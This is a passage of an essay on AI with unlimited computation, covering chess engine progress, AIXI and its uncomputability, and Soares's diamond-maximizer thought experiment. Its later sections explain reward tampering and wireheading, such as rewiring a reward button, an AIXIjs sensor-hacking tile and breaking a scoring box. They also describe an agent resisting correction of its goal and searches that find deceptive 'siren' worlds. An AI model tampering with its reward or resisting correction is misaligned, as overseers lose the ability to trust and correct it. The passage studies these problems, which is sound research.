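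Computation therefore helped in two ways, by searching deeper during a game and by producing a better evaluation function beforehand. One reader gave an example from Go in a discussion of Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). KataGo, a program with a trained network, reached the rank of a strong amateur on one processor core while running a single simulated line of play per move. Older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters of computers, but the reader also thought it implausible that anyone could have trained such a network on the hardware of twenty years earlier. Improving Stockfish takes a lot of computing too, because its developers test changes in huge numbers of games. When they announced version 17.1, they described reliable access to testing machines as "key for the progress of the engine".

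This supports the view that computation can find a missing program. It worked in chess because a finished game can be scored exactly with little computation, and because people had already written the learning method.

### Separating speed from programming

Several researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress came from faster machines. They mostly use Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the results of their games. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% in their games.

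In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of computing power. They did much the same for Go and three practical fields.

| Field | Observations | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained |
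|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | 22 | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | 33 | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In all five fields, steady improvement took exponential growth in computing. The percentages include some gains from software, because programmers were improving their methods as computers became faster and the lines were fitted to computing power alone. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, saying that their figure includes "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They argue that computing power causes better performance, since engineers test this directly and organisations have paid heavily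 for bigger machines. That is convincing, but it doesn't establish that 88% of the progress in chess was due to hardware. The protein-folding result rests on five data points, and the drilling result on one company, after the researchers had removed the trend over time.

Grace reached a lower figure from rating lists and earlier experiments. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware seemed to account for about half of this, though she called the estimates "very noisy". The results for Go looked similar. Hardware's contribution was hard to isolate when the top rating on a major Swedish list jumped in 2008, because the list moved to faster computers at about the same time as it added a much stronger program. She also warned that easily measured skills may improve faster than others because developers aim at them.

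A more direct approach is to run a newer program at an older computer's speed. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke (2020) played Stockfish 8 against slower versions of itself and older programs, limiting the number of positions it could search. The slowed program still matched Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at about the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. On this estimate, a better program could have beaten the champion three years before Deep Blue did, without a supercomputer. But the estimate relies on matching old speed measurements, not on games played on a real 486, and the slowed program may have had more memory than a machine of that period.

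*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) describes the reverse test, running Rebel 6, a strong 1990s program, on a modern processor. Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. Hippke estimated that hardware roughly 200 times faster had gained Rebel 274 rating points out of a total gap of 1,215, which attributes 23% of the progress to hardware and 77% to software. The estimate depends on those few draws and on combining two rating lists.

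The 88% that Thompson and colleagues found measures how closely ratings and computing power rose together, while hippke's result shows how an old program performed on a new machine, so the two don't conflict even though they look like opposites. The share of improvement due to hardware also depends on the period. When hippke compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13, released eight years later, the older version needed about 32 times as much computing to keep up, and hardware improvement over those years closed about half the gap. The games were very short, and gains from speed shrink as programs get stronger.

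Christiano points out another reason why there is no single correct share. Some software is better mainly because its designers built it for bigger computers, and it might have little advantage on an old one. He proposed comparing an old program and a new one on both old and new machines, to separate this kind of improvement from improvements that help at any speed.

Extra speed has often not been enough for an older program to beat a newer one. *The future of computer chess*, a forum discussion (syzygy, 2025), describes a match in which Fruit 2.1, a program from 2005, lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish despite having a thousand times as much thinking time on the same hardware. These results are in some tension with Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which ranks growth in computation above clever methods, although some of the better methods came from computation.

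### What the rules of chess provide

Shannon thought chess a good problem to start with because both the allowed moves and the goal are "sharply defined". The rules determine exactly what position follows from any move, so a program has a perfect world-model from the start. They also define winning, so nobody has to devise a test for success. Both players can see the whole board, and the program only has to name a move to act. A medical researcher with an infinitely fast computer has no such rules for the human body.

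Small changes to the game show how much these features matter. Backgammon adds dice, but a program can average over the possible rolls because it has the exact odds. In Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players cannot see each other's moves, an infinitely fast program could calculate the best strategy under this uncertainty, but not where the opponent's pieces are.

Even in ordinary chess, beating a particular person can take more than perfect play. If the starting position is a draw, full search gives every drawing move the same value, even if some would be harder for this opponent to answer. The program would punish a mistake but would not choose moves to provoke one. To win more often, it would need to predict which mistakes the opponent was likely to make, which would require evidence about the opponent, such as a record of past games.

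## AIXI: a general agent that needs unlimited computation

A chess program gets its world-model from the rules of the game. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what a program could achieve without being given any rules. He pointed out that unlimited computation makes perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely enough to write even an extremely slow program for them. He proposed AIXI as a definition that covers all of these problems. AIXI is an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings and tries to collect as much reward as possible in any world that a computer program could generate.

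AIXI is probably the best evidence for the view that computation can substitute for ingenuity. Its formula fits on one line and contains no facts about chess, cars or any other subject. It combines Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction, with a search through future actions that resembles Shannon's search through chess moves.

### Predicting with every program at once

Ray Solomonoff published his theory of prediction in 1964. Suppose an observer has seen a string of bits and wants to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have printed the string so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of a string x, before anyone has seen any data, is then

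ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer with unlimited memory. Short programs count for more, in keeping with Occam's razor, but every program that fits the data keeps some weight.

Suppose just two programs fit the data, one 3 bits long and the other 5. (On a real universal machine, infinitely many longer programs would fit too.) Their weights are 1/8 (or 4/32) and 1/32, so the shorter program gets 80% of the total. If the shorter program prints 0 next and the longer one prints 1, the observer should give 0 an 80% probability. If a 1 appears, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

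### Choosing between two levers

To turn this predictor into an agent, Hutter lets the programs respond to actions. In cycle k, the agent performs an action aₖ, and the world returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. This continues until a final cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple version of the formula for the next action:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

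It is easiest to read from the right:

- Each q is a program that might be generating the world. The last sum includes only programs that turn the actions a₁ to aₘ into exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ, including those that the agent has already received.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ before the brackets adds up the possible responses of the world, weighted by the programs that predict them, and each max picks the best action at that point. The search is like the one in chess, with an average over possible worlds where the chess program has an opponent.
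- The arg max at the front selects the first action of the best plan.

A world with dice in it counts as a mixture of programs, one for each way the dice might fall.

Take the 3-bit and 5-bit programs again, and suppose they are two theories about a machine with two levers.

| | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit program (80%) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5-bit program (20%) | 1 | 2 |
| Expected reward | 1 | 0.8 |

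With one pull remaining, the agent should choose the left lever. With three pulls remaining, it should try the right lever first, because the payment will reveal which program is correct. That first pull is worth 0.8 on average. Each of the other two is worth 1.2, since the agent will then take 1 from the left lever in four cases out of five and 2 from the right lever in the fifth. The total is 3.2, compared with 3 for pulling the left lever every time. The formula makes the agent experiment when the expected gain from the information exceeds the expected loss from the experiment, without a separate instruction to explore. With exactly two pulls remaining, both plans are worth 2, so the formula does not favor either one.

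Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though he put the word in quotation marks and described AIXI as a definition more than an algorithm. *MIRI’s Approach* accepts a good part of this claim: researchers know roughly how to solve any problem with a reward signal by brute force. (Goals that do not arrive as a reward, such as filling the universe with diamonds, are another matter.)

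### Whether an instantaneous computer could run it

In an online argument in 2016, an enthusiast claimed that a few lines of code would produce human-level intelligence or better, given infinite computing resources and some vagueness about the goal. He cited AIXI as proof. A sceptic replied that AIXI is not computable, so nobody would know what to run even on a machine that could execute any finite number of steps instantly. The enthusiast answered that the calculation can leave out very long programs because they have so little weight. The sceptic said that this would only approximate AIXI and might not behave intelligently.

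The sceptic was right about AIXI itself. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the usual reason, the halting problem. Leaving out long programs doesn't solve this, because short ones have the same problem. A 40-bit program that has run for a trillion steps without printing anything may print exactly the right data on the next step, or it may run forever. Its weight belongs in the sum only if it prints the data.

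Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's actions. Someone could then write a world that runs the same program, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first does anything else. This world is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w. As the agent continues to receive no reward, the reward it expects from its usual behaviour falls close to zero and eventually below w. Doing something else is worth at least w, so AIXI should depart from its own predicted action, which is a contradiction.

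They also measured how far out of reach AIXI is. A first-level oracle is a hypercomputer that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. A second-level oracle does the same for programs that can consult the first, and so on upwards. The table gives the lowest level of oracle that they showed to be enough for each version. (ε is a small shortfall in reward that the user is willing to accept.)

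| Version of AIXI | Always the best action | Always within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Second level | First level |
| Infinite lifetime, original definition | Third level | Second level |
| Infinite lifetime, revised definition | Second level | First level |

Finding the exact best action is harder because actions can tie. With two levers and two programs, comparing a few fractions shows whether two plans have equal value. AIXI's values are infinite sums, so two values whose approximations agree to a million digits may still differ later. The original definition adds another difficulty because it counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the world, while another gives a single tiny reward in a world that continues. Under the original definition, AIXI takes the second action. The revised definition counts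 every reward the agent receives.

A task that needs only a first-level oracle is limit-computable, which means an ordinary computer can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settle near the right one. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter later found that this is true only of the versions in the table's first-level cells. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise it can't guide practical work.

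The owner of Finney's instantaneous machine could run 10^1000 steps and get the provisional answer at once, but wouldn't know whether it was any good, because nothing signals when the answers have settled. Leike and Hutter also proved that, for some universal machines, no computable program stays within 1/9 of the best value (on a scale from 0 to 1), even over a finite lifetime. So the enthusiast was wrong to assume that a good approximation would come automatically.

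### Versions that finish

The sceptic's other claim, that nobody would know what to run, is harder to defend, because Hutter had already written out a version that always finishes. He called it AIXItl, after its two limits. It considers only programs up to l bits long, and allows each of them t steps per cycle. Every candidate program proposes an action and also estimates the reward that its own policy will earn, according to AIXI's weighting of possible worlds. AIXItl then works as follows:

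1. List every string up to a chosen length and check whether it is a valid mathematical proof that some program never overestimates its reward.
2. Keep the programs with such a proof, and discard any that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If one doesn't answer within t steps, set its estimate to zero.
4. Perform the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.
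5. Add the world's response to the history and repeat from step 3.

The proofs prevent AIXItl from choosing a bad program that overstates its expected reward. Checking them is a preparatory stage whose length grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. AIXItl then needs about 2^l × t steps per cycle. With proofs of up to 10,000 bits, there are around 10^3010 strings to check, so nobody will ever run AIXItl on a serious problem. On Finney's machine, both stages would finish instantly.

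An ordinary programmer with Hutter's article could therefore write a program for that machine to run. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its limits with a short enough proof that it never overestimates its expected reward. He also lists gaps in this guarantee. A program may act well even if no one can prove that it avoids overestimating, or it may need far longer to justify a good action than to find one. AIXItl can also switch programs from one cycle to the next, so a program may have to continue a plan that it would never have started.

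AIXItl belongs to a family of methods that began with Leonid Levin's universal search of 1973. Levin's method applies to problems where a program can check a proposed answer. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a share of the time proportional to 2^(−ℓ), and stops as soon as one produces an answer that passes the check. If a program of ℓ bits can find and check an answer in t steps, the search takes about 2^ℓ × t steps at most. Computer scientists often call the factor 2^ℓ a constant because it does not grow with the size of the problem. For a 100-bit program it is about 10^30, so an answer that the right program would find in one second takes the search up to 4 × 10^22 years.

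Unlimited finite computation removes this factor. It also removes the need to choose a step limit in advance, provided that some program can solve the problem. If none can, the search never ends. The machine still needs a verifier, as it did when the programmer was searching for an intelligent program.

Researchers have built much more limited methods based on these. According to Hutter, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver was the first practical implementation of universal search, and it learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. The best-known approximation of AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the set of all programs with context tree weighting, an efficient method that averages over simple models of how recent events predict the next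 one. MC-AIXI-CTW also samples some possible futures instead of doing the full search through future actions.

The same agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified Pacman and a small version of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter thought it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games that way. In 2015 DeepMind reported a single method that learned 49 Atari games, though it trained a separate neural network for each game. MC-AIXI-CTW's results show that AIXI's design can work on small problems. They are weaker evidence about the full version, because the smaller agent's simple models leave out most of the programs that make AIXI general.

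### What the agent still has to observe

Solomonoff induction learns from very little data, and the proof also shows why it needs some. Suppose the shortest program that prints a certain infinite sequence is 1,000 bits long. Before any data arrive, the predictor gives that sequence a weight of at least 2^(−1000). Each time the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of 50% or less, the weight of the sequence so far falls by at least half. That weight can't fall below 2^(−1000), so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

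In general, if K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence, the predictor makes at most K such errors. Hutter gives a similar bound for worlds that involve chance, where the expected sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities is at most about 0.35 × K, plus a constant. Neither bound depends on computing speed, because the predictor already has unlimited computation. Its remaining errors come from having too little data.

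Hutter regarded the distinction between using data efficiently and using computing time efficiently as one of the main insights behind the theory. In encryption, for example, finding a private key from a public one can take an enormous amount of calculation, but the public key already contains all the necessary information. AIXI, or any other agent with an instantaneous computer, could easily find the private key.

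Acting is harder than predicting, and the bound of K errors for prediction does not apply to it. For example, a lock might open for only one 20-bit code and give no hints about wrong ones. An agent may have to try 1,048,575 wrong codes first, even though the lock can be described in about 20 bits plus a fixed amount. A predictor watching someone else open the lock would learn the code immediately. The agent has to enter codes at the speed of the keypad, however fast it thinks.

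Some mistakes cannot be undone. In another of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action leads either to a reward of 1 in every later cycle or to a reward of 0 forever, and nothing indicates which action has which result. No agent can do well in both versions of this world. Hutter suggests that it would be fairer to count the wrong choice as a single error, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. That may be a better way to grade the agent, but an agent that chose wrongly would still get no reward in any later cycle.

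A robot controlled by AIXI might work perfectly until its battery was nearly empty, then stop for good before it could learn that batteries need charging. Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, just as animals rely on reflexes or a protected childhood.

Defenders can reply that the agent doesn't have to make every observation itself. If somebody gives it relevant information z in the first cycle, Hutter's bound depends only on how many more bits it would take to describe the world to someone who already had z. A good scientific library could therefore prevent many mistakes. An infinitely fast reader would learn more from that library than any human could, but the library would contain only what people had already observed and written down.

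### A prior that prevents experiment

The weights 2^(−ℓ) depend on which universal machine runs the programs, because a theory that takes 20 bits to write in one programming language may take 200 in another. For prediction, this matters little because switching machines changes the maximum number of errors by a constant. In 2003, Hutter thought AIXI also depended only slightly on the choice of machine.

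*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI's behavior can depend completely on the choice of programming language. In the lever example, suppose that the shortest program in a different language represents a third theory, in which the left lever pays 1, but anyone who touches the right lever gets nothing from then on. Let this theory have 90% of the weight, and the two earlier ones 8% and 2%. With 1,000 pulls remaining, trying the right lever first is worth about 120 on average, while pulling the left one every time is worth 1,000. The agent therefore always pulls left. All three theories predict that the left lever pays 1, so pulling it never provides evidence against the third theory. If the 5-bit theory is true, the agent will earn half of what it could have earned, however long it runs.

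Leike and Hutter call their general version the dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions) and construct a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They give this world a very large weight. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than a small reward ε by doing so. With ε at 0.01, this world has about 99% of the weight at the beginning, and still has 99% after the agent has followed the policy for a million cycles.

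If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will do the same, and its guesses will be less accurate than coin tosses. An agent that cares only about the next reward doesn't have this problem, because a threat about the future can't deter it.

This also undermines the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed, since it uses the same kind of weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the agent and the measure use the same universal machine. If their machines are mismatched badly enough, AIXI scores close to the minimum, and for some machines doing nothing is almost optimal. Hutter had also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter found that this is true of every agent, because for any policy, some world rewards exactly that policy and punishes the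 alternatives. They conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both substantial and independent of the choice of machine.

One defence is that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that people should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The length of the program a machine needs to imitate a good one doesn't reliably identify bad machines either. When ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate the machine it was built from. The proofs show what can happen after an unlucky choice of machine, but not how likely such a choice is in practice.

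Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates to be best. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible in any computable world, whichever universal machine it uses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit-computable version. However, BayesExp has to try actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the formal standard by falling into a trap and then acting as well as possible inside it. In worlds where every mistake is reversible, an agent that plans far enough ahead approaches the best possible performance without any such remedy.

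A faster computer wouldn't change the dogmatic agent's decision, because the agent already has unlimited computation and has correctly calculated that experimenting isn't worth the risk, given what it believes.

### An agent outside its world

Hutter represents the agent and the world as two separate machines. The agent writes its actions on one tape, the world writes observations and rewards on another, and neither can reach the other's working memory. But a real computer is part of the world it acts on, so somebody can unplug it, damage it or change its program. Researchers call such agents embedded, and AIXI's formula does not describe them.

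The source of the reward is also part of the world. *MIRI's Approach* describes an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI would become very good at answering. But if the box were breakable, the plan with the highest score would very likely be to open it and make it give full marks every time. Hutter recognised this possibility but thought that AIXI would probably resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. His argument works only if tampering shortens the agent's life. If the altered box would keep giving the maximum reward until the final cycle, altering it is the best action under AIXI's formula.

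AIXI may also have difficulty with other agents. Leike and Hutter note that agents like AIXI generally work well only if the true world is among the possibilities they consider. They regard this as a weak assumption because AIXI considers such a large class of worlds. But AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI may fall outside that class. Hutter listed how one AIXI would behave towards another as one of the questions that researchers had barely explored.

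*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses this gap with a framework for embedded agents that learn alongside other learners. It describes AIXI as a gold standard for a single agent and repeats the warning that a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well.

Bounded agents have a related problem. AIXItl with limits l and t takes about 2^l × t steps to choose each action, but each of its candidate programs can run for only t steps, so none of them can predict an identical rival by fully simulating it. An owner with an instantaneous computer could raise t enough for the agent to simulate a rival that kept the old limits, but a rival with the same kind of computer could raise its limits too.

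## Making diamonds with a computer the size of Jupiter

AIXI pursues whatever its reward signal represents. Nate Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered a goal that comes without such a signal in his 2015 essay *MIRI’s Approach*. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories, whose task is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. The computer runs Python, an ordinary programming language, but Soares wrote that nobody yet knew what program to write for this task.

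The case removes most of the usual obstacles, because the agent has plenty of computing power and many ways to observe and act, and its goal sounds simple. Soares defines diamond as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and he lets the computer take apart anything to get the carbon. The definition has loopholes, since the central atom of neopentane, a gas, also fits it. But only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms qualifies, while nearly all of a diamond's do, so an agent that followed the definition would still make diamond. The hard part is getting a program to apply the definition.

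### Where brute force stops

Soares divides the work into three steps, in what he admits is a wild simplification:

1. Model the world, using observations to build and refine a world-model.
2. Predict what would happen under different plans.
3. Rank the predicted futures, and carry out a plan that leads to a good one.

The computer can build a kind of world-model by brute force, testing every program up to some length against its observations, as AIXI does. It can use the programs that match to predict what the sensors will show next, but it can't tell what each part of a program represents. Suppose one matching program is ten million bits long and correctly predicts every reading in the laboratory, and one of its memory cells contains the number 6. That might be the atomic number of carbon, the number of robots in the room, or a counter that corresponds to nothing outside the program. Another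 matching program may predict the same readings without representing atoms at all. Running both programs a trillion more times would produce more predictions but wouldn't show what the cell represents.

The computer doesn't need labels if something else scores its answers, as Soares's box does for questions about pictures. It gives the answers it expects to score highest, without having to find the part of a program that represents a cat. The same method works if the box scores answers to questions about a conversation, so Soares considers vision and language solved by brute force, though not in any practical sense.

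Nothing scores diamonds in this way, so for the third step the computer has to look inside each predicted future and count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Soares wrote that researchers had no method for building a world-model that allows this, even by brute force, and that they couldn't yet brute-force the other two steps either.

### Rewards that the computer can change

The programmers could try adding a score, such as a reward button that a supervisor presses whenever the computer seems to be making progress with diamonds. They know where the button's signal enters the computer, so they can label that part of the world-model by hand. The computer would then look for the plan that produces the most reward, which may be to rewire the button rather than make diamonds. The box in the vision and language examples has to be indestructible for the same reason.

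*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a grid world where one tile lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every reward reads as the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 9 × 10^15. The agent can't earn nearly as much by following the rules, so an agent that maximizes only reward should go to the tile.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly written reward, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. If the computer were rewarded for the weight of what it delivered, delivering gravel instead of diamonds would be gaming, and altering the scale would be tampering. An agent can tamper with people's feedback, the observations, the code, or the memory register that holds the result. For example, players can run arbitrary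 code from inside Super Mario World, so an agent could in theory use code to raise its own score.

A more careful definition of the reward can rule out gravel, but tampering needs a different remedy. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that preventing it requires a design in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal and can't gain control of it. Such a design is hard to achieve when the agent has factories, laboratories and an internet connection.

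Another approach is to leave tampering possible but give the agent no reason to do it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a toy grid world in which an agent should gather diamonds and avoid rocks. A diamond counts as +1 and a rock as −1, but the grid has a tile for each of these settings, and the agent can switch a setting between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. With one diamond and five rocks, an agent that leaves the settings alone can score 1, while an agent that first switches the rock setting can score 6.

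*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes that the agent judge every predicted future by the agent's current reward function, even if that function would later change. Under the current function, a future with one diamond and five rocks is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent has no reason to touch the switch. This works in a grid world, where a prediction lists the rocks and diamonds, but the Jupiter-sized computer can't count them in an opaque program's prediction.

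### A goal whose terms disappear

Programmers could avoid opaque programs by writing the world-model themselves, as a list of atoms and the bonds between them, which would make diamond easy to count. But a computer this powerful would probably discover that the list is wrong, or at least incomplete, because atoms consist of smaller particles that obey quantum mechanics. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, it can no longer tell which futures satisfy its goal.

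De Blanc's remedy is to translate between the models. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A program looks for two translations, one in each direction, that make the models' behavior match as closely as possible. To test them, it translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of a move there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will see. It then makes small changes to the translations and keeps those that reduce the differences.

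The table gives the best result of ten runs. Its last column shows the result of applying the same translation to a different goal, which is to stand at the third of the original four places.

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | About 0.5 |
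| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation gives the answer most people would expect for the original goal. It sends the agent to the fourth place for the other goal, though a programmer who wanted the agent three places from the left might object.

Unlimited computation would help De Blanc's method, which becomes too slow for large models. The computer could treat the whole memory of a surviving program as a single state and search for the best match between that program's states and a crude handwritten model of atoms. This may be the closest thing to a brute-force answer to Soares. But the method scores translations by how well they preserve what the sensors would show and how actions would change it, and two futures can produce identical sensor readings even if only one contains diamond. De Blanc called his method ad hoc.

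*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a related approach in which programmers describe the objects they care about and the agent finds the matching objects in the model it learns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that a mistake in the model then becomes a mistake in the goal, so the agent should update its goal as its model improves. But the agent may have a reason to prevent those updates. If it mistakes glass for diamond and expects to be corrected, it can predict that it will then make less glass, which is a loss by its current goal.

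### Solving the problem in principle first

Soares thinks that people who can't say how they would write a program for an arbitrarily large computer probably aren't ready to write a practical version. Shannon's search of the whole game tree was useless for playing chess in practice, but it showed later programmers what they were approximating. Soares also mentions that DeepMind's founders saw the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, a theory of how to solve reward problems in principle, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI.

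The reference entry *unbounded analysis* gives a stronger version, in which anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power definitely can't solve it with less. This is true in the sense that any program that works on a laptop would also work on a computer the size of Jupiter. But researchers might find the laptop program by trial and error, without first knowing how to solve the problem with infinite computing power.

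The entry describes how the method can go wrong. Nobody can run the programs, so some errors go unnoticed. A researcher can also assume the difficulty away or hide it behind a symbol. The entry gives the example of a would-be chess programmer who writes the code that displays the board and accepts moves, but leaves a gap for a module that determines the "goodness" of a move. When he tries to fill the gap, he finds that he never knew what goodness was. A diamond program with an empty function called `count_diamond` would have the same problem.

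In a comment on *MIRI’s Approach*, Jacob Cannell suggested that assuming a lot of computing power might make the problem harder. A programmer with a huge computer will tend to predict the far future, where the possibilities multiply exponentially, and must define a goal over all of them. Cannell preferred to start with a small world-model and a simple goal and extend both together, as children seem to do. Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power "can always just... not use it", so having more can't make the problem harder.

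Soares is right about the machine, but Cannell explained that he had meant that the right algorithm is hard to think of. Kaj Sotala made this point more fully. He suspected that the problem of carbon atoms vanishing from the one true world-model arises only because AIXI has enough computing power to use a single true model. A limited agent switches between rough and detailed models as needed. Its programmers would have to make sure that the right arrangement of particles in the detailed model still counts as carbon in the rough one. Sotala expected ordinary machine-learning research to solve this, because any general AI would need it.

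Soares and Cannell also drew different lessons from the history of AI. Soares pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of handwritten rules. Judea Pearl and others later developed a general theory of reasoning with probabilities that replaced many of those rules, although the systems' builders could have concluded that only messy special cases would ever work. Cannell answered that the theory had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were replacing them in most others. Developments since 2015 have supported Cannell's view of how capable systems would arise, but they provide less evidence about whether anyone can specify what such a system should pursue.

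### Searching too hard

Extra computing power can do harm if the agent does use it. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. It passed the test but would have been useless in another room. If Bird and Layzell had tested their designs only in a simulation without radio waves, they would never have learned that this could happen.

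Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, applied the same idea to whole futures. He asked readers to imagine a malicious AI that may only propose future worlds for people to inspect. It would design a "siren world", which the inspectors would find irresistible but which would be full of hidden suffering. An exhaustive search will find siren worlds even without the AI, because they are among the possible futures. Such a search also favours what he called marketing worlds, which nobody designed to be evil but which score highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. A good world is likely to score lower because some of its resources go towards making it good instead.

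He proposed searching less. The inspectors could choose at random among worlds that merely seem acceptable, or consider only the outcomes of 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million worlds. Few of those are likely to be deceptive, as long as none of the decisions puts another powerful optimiser in charge. Searching only a thousand random worlds would be safer, but would probably find nothing worth having.

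Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a small version of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges, and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated n answers to a question, kept the one that a small model liked best, and checked its score with the large model. As n grew, the large model's score rose at first and then often fell. They found that it roughly followed the formula

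R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here α represents how much the search helps at first, and β how quickly the small model's errors take over. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Answers searched | True score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 |
| 1 trillion | −0.17 |

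Choosing from a trillion answers is worse here than taking the first one. The experiments went only up to about 60,000 answers, so the lower rows extrapolate well beyond the evidence. Larger imitators and more training data allowed a longer search before the score fell.

This fits Soares's reply to Cannell, since an owner who knew the best stopping point could stop there and leave the rest of the computer idle. But Gao and his colleagues could locate that point only because they could measure the true score with the large model. To locate it, the owner of the Jupiter-sized computer would have to find out how much diamond the plans really produce.

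### Concepts learned from text

Soares asked Cannell to imagine meeting a programmer from the future who knows how to build a general AI, and whether the programmer would explain how it models the world or say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Large language models have made the second answer look like a good prediction. They learned what people mean by diamond from text, without programmers having to write a definition, and they can explain how diamond differs from glass and graphite in the vocabulary of jewellers, chemists or quantum physicists.

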